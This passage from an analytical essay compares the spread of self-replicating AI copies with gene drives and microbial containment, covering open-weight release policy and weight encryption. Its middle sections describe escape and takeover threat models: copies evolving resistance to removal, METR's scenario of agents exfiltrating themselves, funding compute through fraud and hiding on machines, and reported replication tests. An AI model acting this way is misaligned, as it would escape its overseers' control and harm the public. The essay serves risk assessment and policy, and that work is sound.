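The model also assumes that suitable machines never run out. Scarcity would slow growth but not necessarily end it. If k in the first example fell in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines already taken, the population would level off once it held two-thirds of those machines. That might be a modest number for an AI model that needs data-centre chips, but it could be millions for one that runs on household devices.

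*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies ecology to AI risk more broadly. It derives three risk indicators from theoretical ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, as illustrations of a method for assessing AI applications. For runaway copying, the most useful measurements would be how the copies' success changes with group size and how quickly defenders remove copies.

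### Selection for copies that escape

The discussion so far has treated all copies as alike. If they differ, and pass their differences on, attempts to control them will also change them. This is the central worry in *Evolvable AI*, an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The article defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

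Experiments with much simpler programs show what an ecosystem scenario can produce. Parasites appeared in Tierra, an artificial world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites of those parasites followed. Boudry, one of the paper's main critics, accepts this evidence but notes that such programs stayed inside closed test environments.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that defeat it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The growth equation shows how this could happen. Suppose defenders in the first example raise losses to 0.4 a day, so that 1,000 copies begin to decline, but one additional copy has a heritable difference that keeps its losses at 0.1. The total falls for three weeks, to about 190, and defenders who watched only the total would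 think they were winning. Then it starts to rise. Resistant copies make up half the population by day 23 and nearly all of it soon after.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes even a breeder scenario as likely to become unstable. It contrasts AI with farm animals, which people bred for traits that left them as controllable as before, or more so. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control.

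Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability need not bring any drive to escape, since chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is a good argument about motives but a poor one about agents' ability to spread. Skill at chess doesn't help a program install software on an unfamiliar machine, but an office agent's everyday skills are much the same as those it would need to replicate. A person could direct the agent to copy itself even if it had no drive of its own to do so.

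### Whether copies would evolve

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued earlier, in *The Selfish Machine*, that today's AI is domesticated because companies and customers favour obedient systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that open-weight models have no single breeder, since countless users copy and modify them for their own purposes. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops had no single breeder either. He argues that selection by thousands of people with different aims is still not blind natural selection, and that their variety may make it less likely that one dangerous type takes over.

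The reply works for models that people choose to keep, but it doesn't cover copies that survive because nobody managed to delete them. Boudry concedes this, and expects some AI systems to "go feral", either by accident or because someone releases them. He thinks they would then be very hard to eliminate.

The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, reaches a similar view of present systems by a separate argument. Rainey describes today's language models as showing "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them and the improvements accumulate, but the models don't reproduce. Rainey treats replicating AI lineages as a distinct possibility, in which copies would have descendants and natural selection could act on them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) applies a looser standard and holds that models already meet the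 conditions for evolution, because people copy them, they vary, and some variants get reused more than others. Languages and technologies also evolve by that standard, so we can infer little from it about whether AI will escape human control.

Exact copying is a more serious problem for the evolutionary argument. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* notes that natural selection needs heritable variation. Copying a weights file creates none. If all the copies in an outbreak were identical and stayed that way, a control that worked on one would work on the others in the same circumstances, and the resistant copy in the example would never appear.

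But other parts of an agent can change from one copy to the next. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list parts such as prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights). They would test a system for five properties: whether it can create new instances, whether these inherit changes, how the changes arise, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. In Anthropic's experiment, agents left notes for their successors, which were inherited changes of this kind. But the notes did not compete with one another in a growing population, so the experiment did not show natural selection.

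People whose copies keep disappearing can also edit them and release new versions, much as malware authors do now. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry may therefore be right that controls will lose their effect, even if natural selection contributes little to that.

### Incomplete control

Control can succeed without being perfect. Vaccination, for example, helped eradicate smallpox without reaching everyone. The population has to die out before a version that can escape appears. At a loss rate of 0.4 a day, the 1,000 copies in the first example make about 3,000 further copies before dying out, compared with about 1,000 at a rate of 0.6. If each new copy has the same small chance of being able to escape, the faster response cuts the expected number of escapes by two-thirds. A slow, partial response is the most dangerous because it favours resistant copies and gives them time to appear.

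Boudry expects a long arms race with no final victory for either side. For decades, computer viruses have changed to evade detection and defenders have adapted, with costly but not catastrophic results. The comparison is reasonable for a feral AI about as harmful as a computer virus. It is less reassuring for a model that could help someone do far more harm. Either way, a permanent population of copies would mean that prevention had failed.

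Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to avoid that race by keeping AI reproduction under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". A developer can come close to that level of control over a closed model, but nobody can for weights that are already public.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, even though he objects in *What Does AI Want?* to the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues rely on. He argues that excessive caution can also do harm, and gives the example of countries that suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots when the disease caused far more of them.

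Rana and Singh propose rules that could work without complete control. Developers of high-impact agents would sign each variant, record its lineage and be able to revoke it. No agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Someone running a modified open-weight model at home could ignore these rules, but they could still limit growth, because each cloud company that refuses unsigned agents leaves copies with fewer places to run.

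One careless holder is enough to leak a model's weights, but copies can multiply only if they keep reaching machines where they gain more than they lose. Widespread good security can therefore stop a population from growing even if some owners do nothing, unless there are enough neglected machines, and they are easy enough to find, for copies to sustain themselves on those alone.

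## Assessing a release that cannot be undone: gene drives and open model weights

Defenders can start shrinking a population of copies only after its release. Before a release, assessors can try to predict whether it will spread, what harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Regulators have worked out such assessments in detail for gene drives, and developers could follow the same steps before publishing a model's weights.

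### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one, at random, to each offspring. If an animal has a rare version of a gene in only one copy, about half its offspring inherit it, and a rare version that doesn't affect survival tends to stay rare. A gene drive is inherited by more than half. The best-studied engineered drives use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The drive cuts the matching site on the partner chromosome, and the cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into it (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018, *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*). The animal then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring, where the process repeats.

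Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If animals mate at random, a share q² of them have two copies of the drive and a share 2q(1 − q) have one. Suppose animals with one copy pass it to 95 per cent of their offspring, the drive does them no harm, and no animal is resistant. The frequency in the next generation is then:

q² + 0.95 × 2q(1 − q)

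| Generation | Frequency of the drive |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% |

At first the frequency almost doubles each generation. If 0.95 is replaced by the 0.5 of ordinary inheritance, the formula gives q, so the frequency stays the same. Mosquitoes can go through ten generations in about a year.

A drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Noble and colleagues give the condition as f(1 + P) > 1, where P is the chance that the drive copies itself successfully and f is a carrier's reproductive success compared with a wild animal's. A drive passed to 95 per cent of offspring has a P of 0.9, so f has to be above 0.53, which means the drive could cut its carriers' reproduction by almost half and still spread. Like the condition for AI copies that work independently, this one compares gains with losses and doesn't depend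 on the initial number of carriers, so a drive of this type has no population threshold to protect against small releases.

### Small releases and resistance

The cell sometimes repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which usually leaves a small error. The drive can no longer cut the altered site, so offspring that inherit it are resistant. If the drive harms its carriers, resistant animals gradually replace them. Some articles had suggested that resistance might prevent drives from invading wild populations, or even that laboratories could treat it as a safeguard.

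Noble and colleagues tested this idea with a computer model that includes chance, which is important when only a few animals escape. In one set of simulations, 15 carriers joined a wild population, bringing the total to 500 animals. The drive reduced reproduction by 10 per cent, and every failed copy created a resistant gene. Whether copying succeeded 15, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, most of the population on average ended up permanently altered, either by the drive or by the resistant genes it had created. The drive still spread, although resistance kept it from taking over completely. Very small releases sometimes died out by chance, but a release of ten carriers was almost certain to invade.

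Distance between populations gave little protection. The researchers modelled five groups of 100 animals and released 15 carriers into one of them. At a copying success rate of 50 per cent, one migrant every two generations made the drive almost certain to invade at least one other group. Resistance already present in the wild held the drive's average peak below 10 per cent only if more than half of the wild genes were resistant.

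These results apply to drives that alter a population, not to suppression drives, which reduce it and might wipe out their hosts locally before any reached another population. Noble and colleagues concluded that nobody should count on containment in general, but they left out local ecology and the difficulty some laboratory animals have mating with wild ones, either of which could stop a particular release.

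Laboratory experiments since then have shown how resistance defeats a drive and how designers can reduce it. Hammond and colleagues reported in 2017 that an early suppression drive spread through caged malaria mosquitoes for several generations, then declined as resistant insects took over. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues aimed a drive at a site where most changes leave females unable to reproduce. It eliminated caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and no resistance that could block the drive took hold. But a wild population is vastly larger than the hundreds of mosquitoes in a cage, so a rare resistant type has more chances to arise. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive*, a modelling study from 2023, still lists resistance as an obstacle. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive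 systems*, note that the usual CRISPR drives also lack a mechanism to confine them to one population. A drive may therefore be too weak to eliminate malaria and still spread much further than intended.

### The steps of an assessment

*Gene drives in our future* (Collins, 2018) summarises the method of a 2016 study of gene drives by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The study defined risk as the probability that some cause, such as a released mosquito, has an effect on a specific thing that people value. An assessor therefore has to start by naming something specific enough to measure, such as a particular bat population or the number of malaria cases in a district, rather than "the environment".

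The assessor then traces each route by which the release could cause harm. A drive that removes a mosquito species might deprive a predator of food, or another mosquito species might take its place and spread a different disease. In 2021, Connolly and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project that aimed to release the insects, identified 46 plausible pathways to harm for one suppression drive in West Africa. Researchers can use such a list to choose experiments, and critics can point to a route that the developers have missed, though the list's length doesn't show that the drive is dangerous.

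Next, the assessor estimates the probability of each link in a pathway to harm. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the drive greatly reduces the mosquito population, a 5 per cent chance that a certain predator depends on the mosquito for food, and a 20 per cent chance that such a predator can't switch to other prey. The chance of harm by this route is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. These figures are invented, and real ones are often little better than educated guesses, but setting out the links at least shows which guess matters most. If better evidence raised the 5 per cent figure to 50 per cent, the chance of harm would be ten times as high.

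The committee also wanted assessors to state their uncertainty, consider the concerns of the people affected, weigh benefits against harms and compare the drive with other ways to achieve the same goal. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so leaving things as they are is also harmful.

The last element is to proceed in stages. The National Academies described five phases: preparation, laboratory work, field research, staged release into the environment, and surveillance afterwards. The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes, revised in 2021, similarly moves from laboratory cages to confined field tests to open releases, with developers and regulators deciding at each stage whether to continue. It suggests that mosquitoes entering field tests should do no more harm to human health than wild ones, and no more harm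 to ecosystems than conventional mosquito control. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2020 that assessors could build on its existing framework for modified insects but needed further guidance on some aspects of gene drives.

International guidance followed under the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on modified organisms within the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024) deals specifically with engineered gene drives. The protocol's parties welcomed it at a meeting that November and invited governments to use it, but did not oblige them to. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) called the meeting's outcome a turning point. The Third World Network, a campaign group, doubts how far the guidance can help officials protect nature and public health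 from such an experimental technology. Both groups have a stake in the argument, and neither view has been tested in practice, because no one is known to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild.

### Where staged testing fails

Staged testing works when a bad result at one stage can stop the next. If a drug fails a small trial, the company can withdraw it, and only the volunteers have been exposed. With a self-sustaining gene drive, a small open trial may already be a full release. In Noble and colleagues' model, releasing ten animals is enough for the drive to spread, and releasing ten thousand mainly makes it spread sooner. The National Academies committee judged in 2016 that there wasn't enough evidence to support releasing gene drive organisms, but it supported controlled field trials. Noble and colleagues warned that even contained field trials could lead to unintended spread.

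A self-spreading agent has escaped from a field trial before. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit virus in pens on Wardang Island when it escaped to the mainland, probably carried by flies. After a formal assessment, New Zealand's government decided in 1997 not to import the virus. Within weeks, farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it.

Gene drive developers can first test insects with a modification that doesn't spread. Target Malaria, a research consortium working towards gene drive mosquitoes, released modified sterile males in Burkina Faso in 2019. Such trials show how far released insects fly, whether traps catch them and whether local people accept the work, but not how a drive behaves in the wild. Biologists are also designing drives that run out after some generations or spread only if many modified insects are released, which would make a small trial informative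 and still reversible. For a drive without such limits, developers need the evidence normally required for full release before they run the first open trial.

Risk also grows with the length of exposure. If a release has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing serious harm, a trial that ends after a year carries a 1 per cent risk, while a release that nobody can stop carries a risk of about 26 per cent over 30 years (1 − 0.99^30). An assessment that covers only the trial period would miss most of that risk.

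### Consent across borders

Some people who might object to a gene drive live away from the release site. Collins lists three groups that the National Academies committee wanted developers to involve: communities near the site, people with a direct professional or personal interest, and wider publics who take part in democratic decisions. National law can give all three groups a voice within one country. But Collins notes that a drive can spread across borders, while both American regulation and the Convention on Biological Diversity assume containment.

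Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter must notify the importing country and obtain its agreement before first shipping a modified organism for release there. This procedure applies to shipments, not to a mosquito that flies across a border. The Third World Network argues that self-spreading organisms make such crossings almost inevitable and so undermine the procedure. The argument is sound for self-sustaining drives. A country could ask all its neighbours for consent, but a drive that might spread across a continent would need the agreement of dozens of governments, any of which could block a measure the others wanted.

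Countries may also disagree about whether a species is a pest. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, for which the country had reportedly considered gene drives. New Zealand's possums came from Australia, where they are native and protected. A few possums with a gene drive, carried across the Tasman Sea by accident or on purpose, could cause an ecological problem in Australia.

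A government can also withdraw its consent after a release. In August 2025, soon after Target Malaria had released another batch of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, Burkina Faso's government ordered the consortium to stop all its work in the country and said the remaining samples would be destroyed. The consortium said it had followed national rules, and the national biosafety agency had authorised the release. Opponents had long objected to foreign-funded experiments in the country. The government's decision was effective because the insects could not sustain the modification. If they had carried a self-sustaining drive, the same order would have ended the research but left the drive in the mosquito population.

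Other African projects have continued. At a conference in Arusha in June 2026, Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute presented work on mosquitoes modified so that they can't carry or transmit malaria parasites, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). In November, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) described gene drive research as "nearing Africa" and asked who would control its risks, rules and use.

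International meetings have so far produced cautions and procedures but no common decision on releases. In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that their call for precaution could also apply to some organisms with gene drives. In 2018 they asked governments to consider releasing these organisms only after case-by-case risk assessment, with risk management and, where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and campaign groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology and rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

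The Convention's parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention gene drives. Much of the preceding negotiation on synthetic biology had concerned a plan for training and sharing technology. In August, the draft in the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026) still left open whether parties would adopt that plan or merely take note of it, and whether to call it voluntary. Delegates at the August talks defended case-by-case assessment but disagreed about precaution, according to Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28*. The United States has never joined the Convention, so even a binding decision in Yerevan would not have covered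 one of the main centres of gene drive research.

### Applying the steps to model weights

Publishing model weights resembles releasing a self-sustaining gene drive because nobody can reverse it and it affects people who had no say. But developers can learn more beforehand than gene drive researchers, who have no way to do the equivalent of offering a model to millions of people through an online interface, watching how they use it and switching it off if something goes wrong.

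| Stage | Gene drive | AI model | Can the developer stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Insects in cages | Tests on the developer's own servers | Yes, unless something escapes |
| Confined trial | Large cages or isolated sites | Access for chosen testers, with the weights kept on the servers | Yes, if the confinement holds |
| Open trial | A small release in the wild | Public access through an interface | Probably not for the drive, but yes for the model |
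| Full release | Releases across a region | Publication of the weights | No |

The confined stage can fail if the developer hands over the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. An interface trial avoids handing over the weights, but it tests the model with the developer's safeguards in place, and after publication anyone can remove those safeguards, retrain the model or give it better tools. In Anthropic's experiment with small models, notes from earlier agents were enough to make later ones better at installing a model. A capability test on the day of release therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what people will later do with the same weights.

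Developers can also start with something less dangerous, as Target Malaria did with sterile male mosquitoes. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019, and looked for misuse before releasing each larger one. Each release was permanent, but the smaller models carried less risk. Releasing models in stages works only if abilities increase gradually with size. If self-replication requires several steps to all succeed, a model slightly too weak for one step may look harmless, while the next larger model could complete them all.

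In November 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a threat model it called rogue replication. In this scenario, AI agents get beyond their developer's control after someone publishes, leaks or steals the weights, or after the agents exfiltrate themselves. They earn money, for instance through online fraud, use it to obtain chips, and spread their copies across hidden groups of machines that the authorities struggle to shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to a very large population of such agents, but it was arguing about what might be possible, before anyone had shown the technical steps working together. Palisade's tests in 2026 provided evidence on some of these steps, but not on whether agents could earn enough to pay for their computing.

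METR judged in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication. It based this partly on the length of the software tasks the model could finish, and also on information from OpenAI about how it had trained the model. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person a little over two hours, well below the level that would have worried METR. The judgement fits Palisade's results, in which GPT-5 never produced a working copy. But GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded several times, so an assessment of this kind can go out of date before a slow regulator has reviewed it.

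In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

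The review concerned closed models, but its reasoning matters even more for open ones. Of the three possible grounds for reassurance, only limited capability could still apply after a model's weights are published, and it weakens as people learn to get more out of them. If a risk assessment proves too optimistic, a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

### The case for open release

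Open release has strong arguments in its favour, and some of the research on replication depends on it. The Fudan and Palisade teams could show models copying their own weights only because those weights were public. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals, repeat one another's tests and publish results the developer dislikes, whereas the company controls what they can see of a closed model.

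*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open weights have wider benefits, because they let more people decide how a model should behave, support innovation and science, and reduce dependence on a few companies. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records elsewhere, and a small country can adapt one to a language that no large company serves. These users also benefit because nobody can recall the weights. Their copy keeps working, whereas a company can raise the price of a closed model, change it or withdraw it.

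The balance of evidence also depends on the model. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting those then available, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. It did not rule out restricting later models. For most models published so far, no one has shown that publication caused catastrophic harm, and a rule strict enough to have prevented their publication would have had real drawbacks.

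### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an assessor should count a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from existing models, search engines and other tools. By this measure, a model adds no risk by explaining what textbooks already explain. Their paper criticises earlier studies for measuring what an open model could do but not what a person could do without it. The World Health Organization's standard for modified mosquitoes similarly compares them with wild ones.

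OpenAI applied this approach before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger model, as a hostile user might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not greatly advance what such models could do. This is a far better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, though it can still underestimate what people will do with methods invented after the release.

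The weakness of judging open-weight models by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Modified mosquitoes are compared with wild ones, which don't become more dangerous each time a regulator approves a release. Suppose a rule permits any model release that adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk. Twenty releases could each comply and together multiply the risk by about 2.7 (1.05^20). The rule would also favour a developer who follows just behind a reckless rival, because the rival would already have added most of the risk.

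Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can answer that a developer who holds back a model doesn't remove its rivals' models from the internet. This is correct for a single decision, but a government's rule for all developers affects the whole series of releases. The government could measure each model against a baseline from a fixed date, or limit the total risk it will accept, and still use marginal risk to decide whether a particular release makes matters worse.

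Small additions are especially misleading for self-replication, because they can be enough to push the gain in copies above the loss. In the population described earlier, each successful attempt adds two copies and a tenth of all copies disappear each day. If a copy's daily attempt succeeds 4.5 per cent of the time, 100 copies dwindle to about three in a year. At 5.5 per cent, they grow to nearly 4,000. A new model that raised the success rate by that one percentage point would look like a negligible advance on a benchmark, yet it would turn a population that dies out into one that grows. An assessor therefore has to consider how close existing models are to the point where gains and losses balance, as well as how much the new model improves on them.

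If rivals will publish an equally capable model in four months, releasing one now brings the risk forward by only four months. Those months could still matter, because companies can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an open one. A developer can also publish later if the tests go well, but it can't take back published weights. This favours waiting when a few more months of testing would answer an important question. The case for waiting indefinitely is much weaker, because people who would have benefited from the model go without it.

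## Limits on spread built into the organism or the model

A developer who can't reverse a release can try to limit it in advance by building the organism or model to spread only where something it depends on is present. Biologists have tested such limits in the laboratory for years, and AI developers have begun to try similar ones.

### Two kinds of confinement at once

In August 2015, 27 gene drive researchers published safety recommendations in *Science*. Two of them had recently made a drive that copied itself very efficiently in fruit flies. Only one person had handled the flies, in a laboratory secure enough for mosquitoes carrying human diseases, but a single mistake could still have let the drive into the wild population. The group recommended that laboratories use at least two of four kinds of confinement whenever possible.

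Physical confinement consists of doors, nested containers and careful routines. Ecological confinement means working where escaped animals couldn't survive or find mates, for example by keeping malaria mosquitoes in Boston. Reproductive confinement means using a laboratory strain that can't produce surviving offspring with wild animals. Molecular confinement makes the gene drive depend on something wild animals lack.

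Some laboratories now routinely combine physical containment with a second safeguard. For *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito*, an Imperial College London team kept tropical mosquitoes in a secure insectary in a city too cold for them. The Cornell University experiments in *Fitness effects of CRISPR endonucleases in Drosophila melanogaster populations* paired a secure laboratory with a molecular safeguard.

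The 27 researchers also advised that, until formal rules existed, laboratories should not send each other live organisms that could spread a drive. They suggested sending DNA instead, or the information needed to rebuild the drive, since neither can escape in transit and breed. AI developers have no equivalent precaution, because the information needed to reproduce a model is its weights, and sending those is the same as sending the model.

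### What a confined gene drive depends on

A split drive has two components at separate places in the genome. The first copies itself only in animals that also carry the second, and the second passes to offspring at the ordinary rate of one half. Suppose a fly with one copy of the second component escapes, and it and all its descendants mate with wild flies. Half of its offspring inherit the component, as do a quarter of the next generation and only about one in a thousand descendants by the tenth. The drive soon runs out of animals in which it can copy itself. A mutation could in theory move the second component next to the first, letting the two spread together. The 27 researchers thought this extremely unlikely but still wanted another kind of confinement.

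A synthetic target site drive can copy itself only into a stretch of DNA that researchers have added to their laboratory strain. Wild animals don't have that DNA, so in the wild the drive would pass to half the offspring, like any other gene.

These safeguards would be of limited use if confined drives behaved differently from the standard drives researchers want to study. Champer, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments*, compared the two kinds in fruit flies. In females, three synthetic target drives converted between 52 and 54 per cent of the target genes, compared with 54 and 59 per cent for two earlier standard drives. A split drive converted 74 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a standard drive with the same target. It also created resistant genes in 74 per cent of early embryos, compared with 20 per cent for the standard drive,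 probably because the second component was more active in its new position. Confined drives are therefore good substitutes for most purposes, but predictions of resistance based on a split drive could be badly wrong. The study did not test how often a confined drive would escape.

A drive that needs a synthetic target won't work against malaria, because wild mosquitoes don't have that target. For use outdoors, researchers have proposed drives that spread for a while and then stop. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive made of a chain of elements, in which each element helps the next one spread but nothing helps the first. Ordinary inheritance dilutes the first element until it disappears, then the second declines without its help, and so on down the chain. *Daisy-chain gene drives* (Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues,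 2022) gives the aim as a drive that spreads efficiently through the target population but limits itself beyond it. A European review, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, still classed these drives as theoretical.

Other drives spread only if they start at a high frequency. In one type, called underdominance, animals with one copy of the drive and one wild copy do badly. A rare carrier mates mostly with wild animals, so most of its offspring are weaker. Once carriers are common, wild animals mate mostly with carriers and have the weaker offspring instead. If the two pure types are equally healthy, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the drive would die out if only a few carriers strayed into a neighbouring population. *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives* notes that researchers have built such drives and shown that they work in laboratory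 populations. However, the first release has to be large, as de Haas, Kläy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modelling daisy quorum drive*.

### Microbes that need an artificial nutrient

Microbiologists can confine bacteria by making them dependent on a nutrient that the laboratory supplies. Natural nutrients are a poor choice because other organisms also make them. In *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (2015), Gallagher, Patel and colleagues removed the ability of *E. coli* to make the vitamin biotin, but the bacteria still grew in preparations based on blood and soil. Bacteria that they made dependent on synthetic chemicals did not grow in those preparations.

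An alternative is a kill switch, which makes a cell destroy itself on a signal. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* observes that organisms with kill switches live by default, so they survive if the switch breaks. A bacterium that depends on an artificial nutrient dies without a switch once the supply ends.

Some cells escape containment through mutation. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* reports one design with about one escape per 71,000 cell divisions. The US National Institutes of Health sets a much stricter guideline, which *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* gives as fewer than one escape per 100 million cells. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so even a culture that meets this guideline could contain thousands of escapees.

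| Standard or result | Escape rate | Escapes per litre of dense culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallagher and colleagues, one safeguard | About 1 in a million | About 1 million |
| US guideline | Below 1 in 100 million | Fewer than 10,000 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, several layers | Below 1.3 in a trillion | About 1 at most |

Even with the layered design, an industrial tank of 100,000 litres could therefore produce up to 130,000 escapes. Other teams have reported no escapes, including one whose bacteria, described in *Genetic Code Expansion*, depend on an artificial amino acid. But a team that finds no escapes among N cells can only be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 3/N.

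Layering safeguards can greatly reduce escapes because the escape rates multiply when escapes are independent. If one cell in a million escapes each of two safeguards, only one in a trillion escapes both. But when Gallagher and colleagues added a second safeguard of the same kind, the escape rate did not improve. They sequenced the escaped bacteria and traced the problem to mutations that recurred at a single site. The rate fell only after they had addressed that weakness and combined different kinds of safeguard.

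Safeguards also mustn't weaken the organism much, or a mutant that loses them will outgrow the rest. In direct competition, bacteria with one of these safeguards were 8 per cent less fit than their unmodified ancestors. But when the team cut off the synthetic chemicals and mixed the bacteria with ordinary ones, the escaped mutants' share of the population fell a hundredfold in 60 hours.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

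For an AI model, the closest equivalent to an artificial nutrient is a decryption key. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a chip that can prove it is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. A stolen copy of the file is unusable without the key, and a self-replicating agent could run only on approved machines. If the key also has to be renewed regularly, copies stop working unless the developer renews it, much as the bacteria die without their nutrient.

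This protection slows a model only slightly. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, usually slowed a language model by less than 7 per cent and had almost no effect on large models.

Encryption of this kind protects much better against a distant intruder than against a dishonest data-centre owner or a government that has seized the building. Intel and AMD don't design the protected areas of their processors to withstand someone who can tamper with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported that they had extracted secret keys from these areas in both companies' current server processors. They needed physical access and equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. The result also undermined Nvidia's protected mode, which relies partly on those processors.

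It also fails if an unencrypted copy leaks from elsewhere, such as an intermediate version saved during training. An intruder who takes over an approved machine can use the model there without copying it. And a developer can't offer this protection with an open-weight model, since the weights are published so that people can run them on any hardware they own.

### Weights divided between holders

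A developer can also ensure that nobody holds everything a copy needs. Since 1979, cryptographers have known how to divide a secret, such as a decryption key, into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Suppose five organisations hold one share each, any three shares are enough, and each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that thieves collect three shares that year is about one in 100,000 (10 × 0.01³). If 100 laboratories each hold the complete weights, a lapse at any one of them is enough to leak the weights.

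Dividing the key protects the model in storage, but a chip still has to put the weights together to run it. To avoid this, several holders can each run one part of the model and pass the results along. In 2025 a team at Pluralis Research described a system that keeps changing the parts in matching ways, so that parts stolen at different times don't fit together. Changing them every 30 seconds made responses take about 3 per cent longer. The team tested models with up to a billion weights, which are far smaller than Kimi K3.

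Stricter methods hide the weights from every holder even while the model is running, but they are far slower. In 2023, Dong and colleagues needed about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion weights. An agent would need almost six months to complete a 50,000-token task at that speed.

Holders can collude, and one government can compel all the holders in its territory. They may also all run the same faulty software. Division does not prevent harm that a user causes through ordinary access to the model, and a user can collect the model's answers to train another model. Division can also make a model harder to stop. In the example with five organisations, any three can block the model's use by withholding their shares, but if thousands of strangers run a model together and keep spares of every part, nobody can shut it down.

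### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Encrypting or dividing a model's weights does not help once usable weights are public. A developer who intends to publish the weights can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge that misuse would require.

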